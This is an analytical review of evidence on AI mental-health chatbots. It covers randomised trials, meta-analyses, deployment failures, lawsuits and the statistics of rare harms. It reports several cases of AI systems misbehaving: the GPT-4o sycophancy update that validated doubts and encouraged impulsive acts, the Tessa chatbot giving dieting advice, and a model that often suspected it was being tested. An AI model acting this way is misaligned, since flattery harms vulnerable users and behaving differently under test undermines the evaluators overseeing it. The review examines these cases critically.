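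*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* assigned participants to three weeks with a chatbot designed to deliver solution-focused brief therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, or nothing. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with nothing, and their effects differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. This fits Torous and Cipriani's suggestion that some people benefit from talking to any chatbot. It could also mean that ordinary ChatGPT already does much of what a therapy chatbot does, or that three weeks is too short for a structured treatment to work better.

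### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) reports the largest comparison with human-delivered care. The researchers assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy led by psychologists, or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai users' anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower than those of the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than those of the waiting-list group. A company could use this result to truthfully advertise that its chatbot had outperformed psychologist-led therapy on anxiety.

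The two differences are almost identical because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on what appears to be the same trial, gives the average scores for 977 students.

| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Depression at start | Depression at 12 weeks |
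| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai users' anxiety fell by less than a point. More than half of their lead over group therapy came from the students in group therapy getting worse. Something was evidently making students more anxious that term, and Kai may have protected its users from it, which would be a benefit. But the group therapy did no better than waiting, so it is a poor stand-in for effective human therapy. Its groups had about 20 members, so with equal turns each would have had four or five minutes to speak in a 90-minute session.

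Group therapy did help with depression compared with waiting, and Kai had no clear advantage over group therapy on that outcome. The two differed by 0.65 points, which did not pass the researchers' stricter test for studies with several outcomes. Of the students in group therapy, 91% called the sessions helpful, but their anxiety rose as much as it did on the waiting list, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether the sessions relieved anxiety.

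Kai users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot, so the two treatments took similar amounts of time. They spread that time over about three days a week, and Kai adapted to each student and was available when they were distressed. Any of these features could explain Kai's advantage, and Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate their effects from those of the therapy's content.

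Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky and could contact the student. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human backup. In the longer paper, Shoshani and colleagues suggest using such chatbots as a first step into care or as a supplement to human therapy.

### AI and human feedback in the same treatment

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, made a narrower comparison by changing only one part of a treatment. They enrolled 263 Swedish adults in a trial of a nine-week online CBT course in which participants hand in homework and get written feedback about once a week. For 88 people, an LLM wrote the feedback and a licensed psychologist approved it. For another 88, 13 therapists wrote it, ten of them psychology students in their final semester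 of clinical training. A further 44 took the course without feedback, and 43 were put on a waiting list.

Social anxiety started at about 40 in every group, on a scale from 0 to 68. After adjustment, people who received AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse than those who received human feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stockholm University announced the results in *AI or human?* (2026), with the headline that social anxiety had improved "almost equally".

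When a trial finds no significant difference, the data are compatible with a true difference of zero, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Here the 95% interval ran from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 points against it, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equal. Very small trials rarely find significant differences, so a company that tested its chatbot against a therapist on ten people would probably find none, even if the therapist were better.

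A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. The researchers choose a margin in advance, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept in exchange for something else, such as lower cost. The new treatment passes only if even the pessimistic end of the interval is within the margin:

$$\text{estimated disadvantage} + \text{half the width of the 95\% interval} < \text{margin}$$

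Hlynsson and colleagues set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The sum compared with that margin was 1.15 + 4.76, or 5.91 points, so the AI feedback did not pass. It may still be just as good. In a further analysis, there was about a 79% chance that the two kinds of feedback were within 3.32 points of each other, a 17% chance that AI feedback was worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it was better by more than that.

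The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for 480 people but stopped early, and only 48 of the 88 in each feedback group completed the final questionnaire. With an interval this wide, AI feedback could have passed only by finishing more than 1.4 points ahead. Even with all 480 people, the same dropout rate would have left an interval of about 3.5 points each way, so an exact tie would narrowly have failed.

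The margin also has to be small compared with the benefit of whatever the AI replaces. In the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the researchers expected feedback to improve results by 0.46 standard deviations over the course alone. AI feedback could have lost about two-thirds of that benefit and still passed. They registered the trial in April 2026, seven months after recruitment began, so readers can't confirm from the public record that they fixed the margin before collecting data.

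Feedback made no detectable difference. People who took the course without feedback finished about a point better than people who got it, though only 20 of those 44 completed the final questionnaire. The course seems to account for most of the improvement, because people who took it, with or without feedback, finished an average of 13.6 points below people on the waiting list. If feedback from a person adds little, an AI can match it without being of much use. Hlynsson and colleagues give the same warning and say readers should consider the two results together.

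The researchers also tested whether beliefs about the source matter, by misidentifying the source to half of the people who got feedback. Before treatment, 74% of those asked found the course more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. But what participants were told about the source made no detectable difference to their symptoms. The deception only partly worked, though. People who got AI feedback and were told it was human later rated the source at 35 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). The trial therefore can't show how people would respond if they firmly believed a person was writing to them.

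The psychologist approved every message without changing it, so participants were reading the LLM's own words. Some wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well. Per Carlbring, who led the study, cautions that it did not test AI working entirely on its own. He suggests that a psychologist who only reviews drafts could help more patients, which would be reasonable to test next.

### Loneliness and heavy use

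Symptom scores can improve while someone becomes dependent on a chatbot. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied this risk in a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the trial, quotes the researchers' conclusion that participants were less lonely on average afterwards, but that long daily conversations "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes".

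Random assignment supports neither half of that conclusion. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have become less lonely without one. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship had just ended might have talked for hours because he was miserable. The commentary argues that the findings don't substantiate claims of harm, which seems right, but they don't rule out harm either.

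In the Kai trial, by contrast, students who sent the chatbot more messages improved more. Students with high loneliness wrote about 2,490 words to it each week, compared with 1,217 for those with low loneliness. Again, students chose how much to write, and those who felt the chatbot was helping may simply have kept using it. To find out whether heavy use helps or harms, researchers would have to randomly limit some users' time with the same chatbot and follow everyone for months, measuring how much they see other people as well as how they feel.

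### Pooled results

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a recent meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations more than the comparators did, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison groups recovered, about 58 of every 100 chatbot users would. A more cautious calculation widened the interval to include no effect. For anxiety, the average extra reduction was 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.31.

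These effects are small, but they would be worth having from something that costs very little and is available at any hour. A bigger problem is that the estimates may be unreliable, since the reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Bias is hard to avoid in chatbot trials because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot and usually rate their own symptoms.

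The average also mixes very different comparisons. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, includes comparators ranging from waiting lists to other chatbots, and treatments lasting from about a week to 16 weeks. Averaging a trial against a waiting list with one against a good workbook doesn't show how well a chatbot performs against either. A health service would learn more from the few trials that compare a chatbot with what its patients would otherwise get.

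Other reviews give broadly similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials and found a small reduction in depression and no significant reduction in anxiety. SmarterArticles describes a larger analysis by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues, published in March 2026, in which chatbots improved depression by 0.31 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The anxiety result is compatible with the November analysis because it lies inside that analysis's interval. Sohn's team rated 35 of 39 trials at high risk of bias and found signs that depression trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the team's averages are probably too high.

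### How few systems researchers have tested

Most LLM chatbots have never been through a trial of this kind. A 2025 review by Yining Hua and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024, and sorted them by whether they tested that the system worked technically, that people would use it, or that symptoms improved. Only 16% of the LLM studies tested for effects on symptoms, compared with 47% of all the studies, which included older chatbots with scripted replies.

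The 16% is therefore a share of published studies, not the share of products that researchers have tested. SmarterArticles argues that the share of products is almost certainly lower, because many apps and general-purpose assistants never appear in academic studies. That is likely, although the 16% also leaves out every trial published since 2024, including Therabot's and Kai's. A buyer would learn more from finding out whether anyone has run a trial of the particular system on offer, and whether the company has changed it since, than from either number. Even during the Stockholm trial, the researchers switched to a newer OpenAI model after the first weeks.

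### Exclusions, follow-up and harm

These trials mostly excluded the people at highest risk, which is a sensible precaution with a new treatment. The Kai researchers turned away students with psychosis, acute suicidality or severe psychiatric conditions, and anyone already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The Stockholm team excluded people with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a suicide attempt in the past three months. Limbic excluded people who said they might harm themselves or others.

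The sample also leaves out people who decline to take part. In the Wysa trial, fewer than one in six invited patients agreed to join. People who decline may dislike the idea of a chatbot or be too unwell to fill in forms, and a service that offered a chatbot to everybody on its waiting list would have to deal with them too.

Screening also doesn't prevent participants from reporting suicidal thoughts later in a trial. In Stockholm, 11 participants, or about 10% of those who answered, reported such thoughts on the final checklist of negative effects. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the treatment. Still, a provider that excludes suicidal people at the start needs a plan for those who become suicidal by week six.

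The trials recorded harm in such different ways that their figures can't be compared.

| Trial | Last results reported | Harm recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therabot | 8 weeks after the start | Staff stepped in 15 times over safety and corrected 13 replies |
| Limbic's app | 6 weeks after the start | 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a new health problem or other adverse event |
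| Kai | 3 months after treatment | Brief increases in distress in 4 of 336 Kai users and 5 of 331 group therapy members |
| Stockholm | End of the 9-week course | An average of 4.4 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback |

The Kai figures, from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), imply that about 1% of users had a bad experience, while the average participant in Stockholm reported four. Kai is unlikely to be that much safer, and the gap probably arises at least partly because the Stockholm team gave participants a checklist of 20 possible negative effects. Nearly half reported feeling more anxious, which is common when a treatment asks people to face their fears. Trials would be easier to compare if they all reported how many people in each group got clearly worse on the symptom questionnaires they already use.

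The longest follow-up in the table is three months after treatment. At that point, Kai users' anxiety was still 1.65 points lower than that of the students in group therapy, but only 64% of participants in the longer paper's sample answered. SmarterArticles mentions a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety at three months, so Kai's result may not be typical. The Stockholm researchers plan to follow their participants for six months and collect the last data in February 2027. These follow-ups are all too short to show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot every night for two years.

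Rare harms are even harder to detect. The Kai trial recorded no serious adverse events among 336 users. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, it would harm about 1,000 of every million users, but a 336-user trial would still have about a 71% chance of including no cases. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and far more to show that the chatbot caused it.

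## What happened when tools left the test

Tools that do well in tests and trials often do worse in ordinary use, usually for reasons that have little to do with the skill the test measured. People stop logging in, leave out important facts, or send data the tool can't read. The clearest examples are older therapy programmes and medical software, because researchers measured how they performed in clinics. For emotional support chatbots, the public record consists mostly of incidents and lawsuits, which can show that a serious failure is possible but not how often it happens.

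### Computerised CBT in general practice

In 2009 the NHS had good reason to offer depressed patients CBT on a computer. Two programmes, Beating the Blues and MoodGYM, had reduced depression in their developers' trials, and NHS treatment guidelines endorsed computerised CBT as a first step. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports a later independent trial, REEACT, which recruited 691 patients from 83 English general practices, all scoring at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

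Every patient could have whatever their GP normally offered. The researchers also gave 210 of them Beating the Blues, a commercial course of eight sessions of about 50 minutes, and 242 of them MoodGYM, a free course of six weekly sessions. Technicians phoned both groups every week to encourage them and fix technical problems.

After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group and 49% of the MoodGYM group still scored 10 or more, compared with 44% of patients who had only their GP's usual care. The trial can't rule out a small benefit. At the optimistic end of the 95% interval, Beating the Blues would have reduced the share still depressed by about 7 percentage points, and MoodGYM by about 11. But Gilbody's team had planned the trial to detect a 15-point improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the results. MoodGYM users did better than the usual-care group at 12 months, but by 24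 months the difference was no longer clear.

Most patients tried the programmes and soon gave up. About 80% logged in at least once, but the typical patient completed only two of the eight Beating the Blues sessions or one of the six MoodGYM sessions. Only about one in six of those who started finished. Patients said that depression made it hard to keep logging on, and that they wanted more help from a clinician. Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015), in *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*, interviewed 36 of them and found that some could not accept therapy without human contact, while others liked the anonymity.

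Gilbody and colleagues blame low use rather than the programmes' content. That explanation fits the figures, but the trial couldn't test it, because nobody knows how the patients who gave up would have done had they continued. The comparison was also demanding, because most patients in all three groups took antidepressants and 19% of the usual-care group said they had used computerised CBT anyway. For an NHS manager deciding whether to buy a programme, it makes little difference whether patients didn't benefit from the sessions or didn't do them.

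The developers' trials were not exactly wrong, but in some of the earlier research, including a trial of Beating the Blues, staff supervised patients while they used the computer. Those trials tested the programme together with a person who made sure patients used it, and the NHS mostly bought the programme without that person.

LLM chatbots may hold people's attention better than scripted courses do, but more use doesn't guarantee a better result. In Limbic's randomised trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, people given the app opened it 2.4 times as often as people given the workbook opened theirs, but they didn't improve more.

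### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few eye specialists to check all its diabetic patients. Google developed an AI system that looks for the damage in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the system with the doctors, nurses and technicians who grade these photographs for the national screening programme. On 25,326 images, the system caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the human graders caught 74%. The system also raised false alarms on about 4% of healthy images, compared with 2% for the graders.

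This was a better test than most that chatbots have taken. The human graders were the people who do the job, the images came from the patients the system would serve, and a panel of retinal specialists settled the disputed cases. But the comparison left out every image that either the system or the grader marked as unreadable, about 15% of the total. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the system's results.

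Unreadable images were a large part of the problem in clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using the system. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delay. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

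Suppose that 100 patients have damage that needs treatment and the system rejects the photographs of 20. If it catches 97% of the rest, it finds about 78 on the day. The other 20 need time off work and a lift to the second clinic. If half of them go, and the specialist misses nobody, the programme finds 88. That might still be better than waiting up to ten weeks for a human grader, but it is well short of 97.

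The system's accuracy held up fairly well on live patients. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked every image. It caught 91% of the cases, while the specialists caught 85%. The original test had therefore measured a real ability, but it didn't account for the lighting, the internet connection or the patient's journey, and a clinic could improve some of these without changing the AI.

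The vignettes used to test therapy chatbots rarely include someone who writes three words and disappears, or someone who is too drunk to make sense.

### When people use the LLM themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an LLM's knowledge reaches the person using it. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about physical illness, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers first gave the full text of each scenario to three LLMs and asked which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care the patient needed. Then they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them the same questions. Some had to consult one of the LLMs, and the rest could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

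| Who identified a relevant condition | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| LLM given the whole scenario | 95% |
| LLM at some point in its conversation with a person | about 69% |
| Person, in their final answer after using the LLM | under 35% |

The first drop came partly from people telling the LLM too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and people added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The second drop came after the LLM had mentioned a correct condition. It typically offered about two possibilities. Only a third of its suggestions overall were right, and people were hardly better than chance at choosing between them.

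People without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that LLM users had. If about a third of LLM users succeeded, roughly 47% of people without one did. On the more practical question of whether to stay at home, see a GP or call an ambulance, both groups were right around 43% of the time. The LLMs alone were right 56% of the time, so users had less to gain from them here than in naming conditions.

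The scoring may exaggerate the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or more chaotically. The LLMs dated from 2024. Current models are much stronger and may ask better questions, but another high exam score wouldn't show that they do. Bean's team found several cases in which an LLM scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while people using that LLM scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

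A distressed person has more reasons to leave things out than someone reading from a script. A woman might ask a chatbot how to sleep better and not mention that she stopped taking her medication two weeks ago, because she is embarrassed or doesn't see the connection. A therapist would normally ask about medication. Vignettes already include the important facts, so the chatbot doesn't have to ask for them.

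Simulated users did not reveal the problem either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. The difficulty of a scenario for simulated patients was only weakly related to its difficulty for people when choosing the right kind of care, and unrelated when naming conditions. This is a serious reason for caution about therapy tests that use simulated clients, such as *TherapyGym* and *CARE-Bench*. These tests may still be useful for finding faults, but a developer who wants to know how real people will fare has to test with real people.

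### Rules that go out of date

Even a tool that works in one place may fail in another, or a few years later. Statistical rules have the longest record of such failures. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery, predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that ten years later it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The patients must have looked riskier on paper, since the predictions had risen, but fewer of them were dying. A surgeon who relied on the formula in 2011 might have talked patients out of operations that were much safer than it predicted.

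A rule can go wrong in this way and still rank people correctly. Models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well in 2012 as in 2003, but increasingly overstated everyone's risk. This drift is easy to correct if someone compares the predictions with recent outcomes.

A rule is harder to repair when the same facts no longer predict the same outcomes. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, found that the relation between people's risk factors and their later arrests changed from one birth cohort to the next. A points system like the one Burgess built for Illinois parolees would therefore make systematic errors about a younger generation, even if it had worked well for an older one.

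A model can lose as much accuracy when it is used on a new group of patients as it can over ten years. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, researchers trained models to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to medication. The models were highly accurate within the trial that supplied their data but no better than chance in other trials. Combining data from several trials didn't help.

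Commercial tools have had milder versions of the same problem. Epic sells hospitals medical records software and models that predict events such as a missed appointment or a dangerous infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that the models performed worse in outside studies than in Epic's own figures, and that results varied widely between hospitals. An updated model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranked patients well by risk but still produced a great many false alarms in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered about 227,000 hospital stays.

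### Limbic's app in NHS group therapy

Some tools seem to do well in ordinary care. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 NHS patients in clinician-led online CBT groups. Between sessions, patients had to do exercises their clinician had chosen, either on worksheets or in Limbic's app, where a chatbot running on GPT-4 talked them through each one. Of the 244 patients, 150 used the app and 94 did not.

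App users did much better. Their recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher, their dropout rate was 23 points lower, and they attended between one and two more sessions. These results come from real patients in five NHS services, and most chatbot studies lack this kind of evidence.

Heavy users of Limbic's app recovered more often, but patients chose for themselves whether to use it. The two groups started with similar symptoms, and the researchers adjusted for those and for some other differences. They couldn't adjust for motivation, which could also explain why heavy users did better.

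The timing of the offer could also have distorted the comparison. Clinicians introduced the app in the first session, so anyone who never returned had little chance to start using it and would probably have counted as a non-user. If 27 people left that early, and 20% of everyone else dropped out later with or without the app, then 20% of app users and 43% of non-users would have dropped out. That would be a 23-point gap even if the app had no effect. Habicht and colleagues don't report when people left, so the real number of early leavers could be much smaller.

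Limbic paid for the study, and six of its seven authors were employees or paid consultants of the company. The authors rightly recommend a randomised trial as the next step. They also estimate that the app generates £228 of value per patient, but a health service shouldn't use that figure in a budget yet, because it rests on the stated assumption that the app alone caused the higher rate of reliable recovery.

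The randomised trial of the app against a workbook suggests a smaller benefit, but it doesn't directly test the NHS result because its participants had no therapist and no group to go back to. An app might do little by itself and still help people come to a group with the exercise done. Use also faded, as it had in REEACT. In this trial, 79% of app users did some of the material in the first week and 19% did in the sixth.

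### A chatbot that changed after its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier randomised trial that assigned 700 women to a scripted version of Tessa or a waiting list. The women who got the chatbot became slightly less preoccupied with their weight and shape.

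In May 2023, shortly before the charity was due to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her advice on cutting calories and losing weight. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A psychologist posted screenshots of similar replies, and the charity took Tessa down. According to NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023), the company that ran Tessa had added a generative AI feature that answered questions. The charity said it was never told about the change and would not have agreed to it.

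The screenshots and the withdrawal are well documented, but whether the advice harmed anybody is not. The trial's result was probably sound too, but the product tested was different from the one that had the same name by 2023. A charity that relies on a trial needs a contract that stops the supplier from changing the system without asking, or at least a rule that any change requires new tests.

### The GPT-4o update

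OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, got through more testing than Tessa's new feature seems to have had. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update did well on automatic tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

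OpenAI said that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. A developer's finding about its own model carries more weight than a stranger's complaint, but this one concerns the model's replies, and the company didn't report how many users acted on them. It did say that it had underestimated how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than the scores, which weakens the case for basing release decisions on metrics alone.

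### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in Florida in 2024, alleged that Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, had drawn him into an abusive relationship with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed, which meant her claims could succeed in law if she proved them. The judge did not decide whether they were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which has close ties to the company, agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

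The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims could all be true, because a chatbot can give a crisis number many times and still say something harmful in between. Such a chatbot would pass a test that only checks for the crisis number.

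On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI itself acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Most safety tests and written cases in chatbot research are short, so they can miss this problem. A system that responds well when someone first mentions suicide may respond badly after many mentions, and the people who keep bringing it up are the ones at greatest risk.

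Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death is difficult, even with the full transcript. It requires knowing what the person would have done without the chatbot, including whether they would have talked to anyone else. Courts can decide whether a company took reasonable care, which is a different and often easier question.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Companies fail for many reasons, so the bankruptcy is not evidence about harm, but it did show that users' conversations could be sold, a risk that no test of a chatbot's replies would detect. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot. In December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would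 include user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. By contrast, when a therapist retires, clients can usually expect professional rules to protect the notes.

### How common serious harm is

Nobody can yet say how often chatbots do serious harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) maps the kinds of harm researchers have described, but scoping reviews aren't designed to estimate how common each harm is. Panellists quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots were probably harming people but that nobody could measure how much. They also credited ChatGPT and Gemini with responding quickly to people who disclose distress and pointing them to reliable help.

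News reports are a poor way to estimate how often chatbot use leads to a mental health crisis. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 articles about 36 mental health crises that people had linked to chatbots. The coverage leaned heavily towards suicides and other severe outcomes. Dividing 36 by nearly a billion users would give a tiny and meaningless number, because most crises never reach a newspaper and some that do would have happened without a chatbot.

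Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. WHO estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are about 11% of the world's population, so at the average rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year. Many would leave behind conversations about their despair. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. Neither change would be visible in the news or in national statistics.

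Testing before release can't settle the matter either, because serious failures may be too rare to turn up. Suppose that a company runs 300 test sessions and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.01$$

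The test result is therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 1%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in every million conversations. Dividing three by the number of clean sessions gives roughly this upper limit.

| Test sessions with no serious failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures per million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
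| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These limits apply only to conversations like the ones in the test, and a sample of typical users would include almost nobody at risk of suicide. If a company ran all 300 sessions with people who showed signs of suicidal planning, or with actors playing them, the limit would still be 1%. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users have such conversations each week. Even at one conversation each, a 1% limit would allow up to 12,000 failures a week.

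The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user, so testers could underestimate the risk even after many sessions without a problem.

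A chatbot can be worth offering even if it sometimes fails, because therapists also sometimes fail suicidal clients, and some suicidal people don't get help in time because they are on a waiting list. Comparing these options requires a failure rate for each, and a provider can estimate the chatbot's only by continuing to count failures after release. In a service with a million conversations a month, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen about a hundred times a month, and the provider could count these cases if it looked for them. To find harms that happen after users close the app, it would also have to follow up with a sample of users and ask how they were.

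## Human override and supervision

If a chatbot gives better answers than therapists, a therapist who checks its answers might make them worse. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), psychiatrists, economists, computer scientists and others address the question "Must there always be a human in the loop?" The Academy printed their responses separately because they did not reach a consensus.

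In many experiments, people could overrule a statistical rule or an AI system. The results give good reason not to have therapists rewrite a stronger system's routine answers, but much weaker reason to remove the people who take over in a crisis or check whether clients are getting better.

### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that a good rule can be plainly wrong about one person. In his example, a formula predicts that a certain professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would rightly ignore the formula. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any rare fact that is missing from the rule's data and plainly makes its prediction wrong.

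In Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The injury and its effect on his plans are both clear. Exceptions in a clinic are rarely so clear. Suppose a formula predicts that a client will drop out, and her therapist disagrees because she seems more committed this time. He could be wrong about how committed she is or about how much commitment matters. If he finds an exception like this every week, most of them probably don't justify overriding the formula.

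LLMs and formulas miss different facts. A formula uses only the facts its builders chose, but an LLM can respond to anything a client types, including that she broke her leg this morning. It can't respond to facts that never come up in the conversation, such as a worried call from her sister to the clinic. A supervisor who took that call has a good reason to overrule the chatbot. A supervisor who has read the same transcript and simply disagrees has a weaker reason, unless the chatbot has made an obvious mistake.

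### Experts who could see the rule's answer

Lewis Goldberg tested whether psychologists could improve on a rule that used five scores to tell psychosis from neurosis. He gave them the rule and let them follow or ignore it for each patient. Every psychologist would have done better by always following it.

Leli and Filskov also showed clinicians the answers from their formula for detecting brain damage. The experienced psychologists improved from 58% correct to 75%, and the interns from 63% to 68%, but the formula alone got 83%. The study's strict group scoring may explain some of the improvement, because clinicians agree more easily when they all see the same answer.

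Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won an annual award, and told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball were more likely to remember some of the winners, but they did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by using it every time.

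In these studies, the people overruling the rule had little information that it lacked. According to Dawes and colleagues, the part of an expert's judgement that a weighted sum of the facts can't reproduce is usually unrelated to the outcome, so overruling the rule on that basis mostly adds error. They also acknowledge that researchers had tried letting people overrule a rule in only a few settings.

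### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

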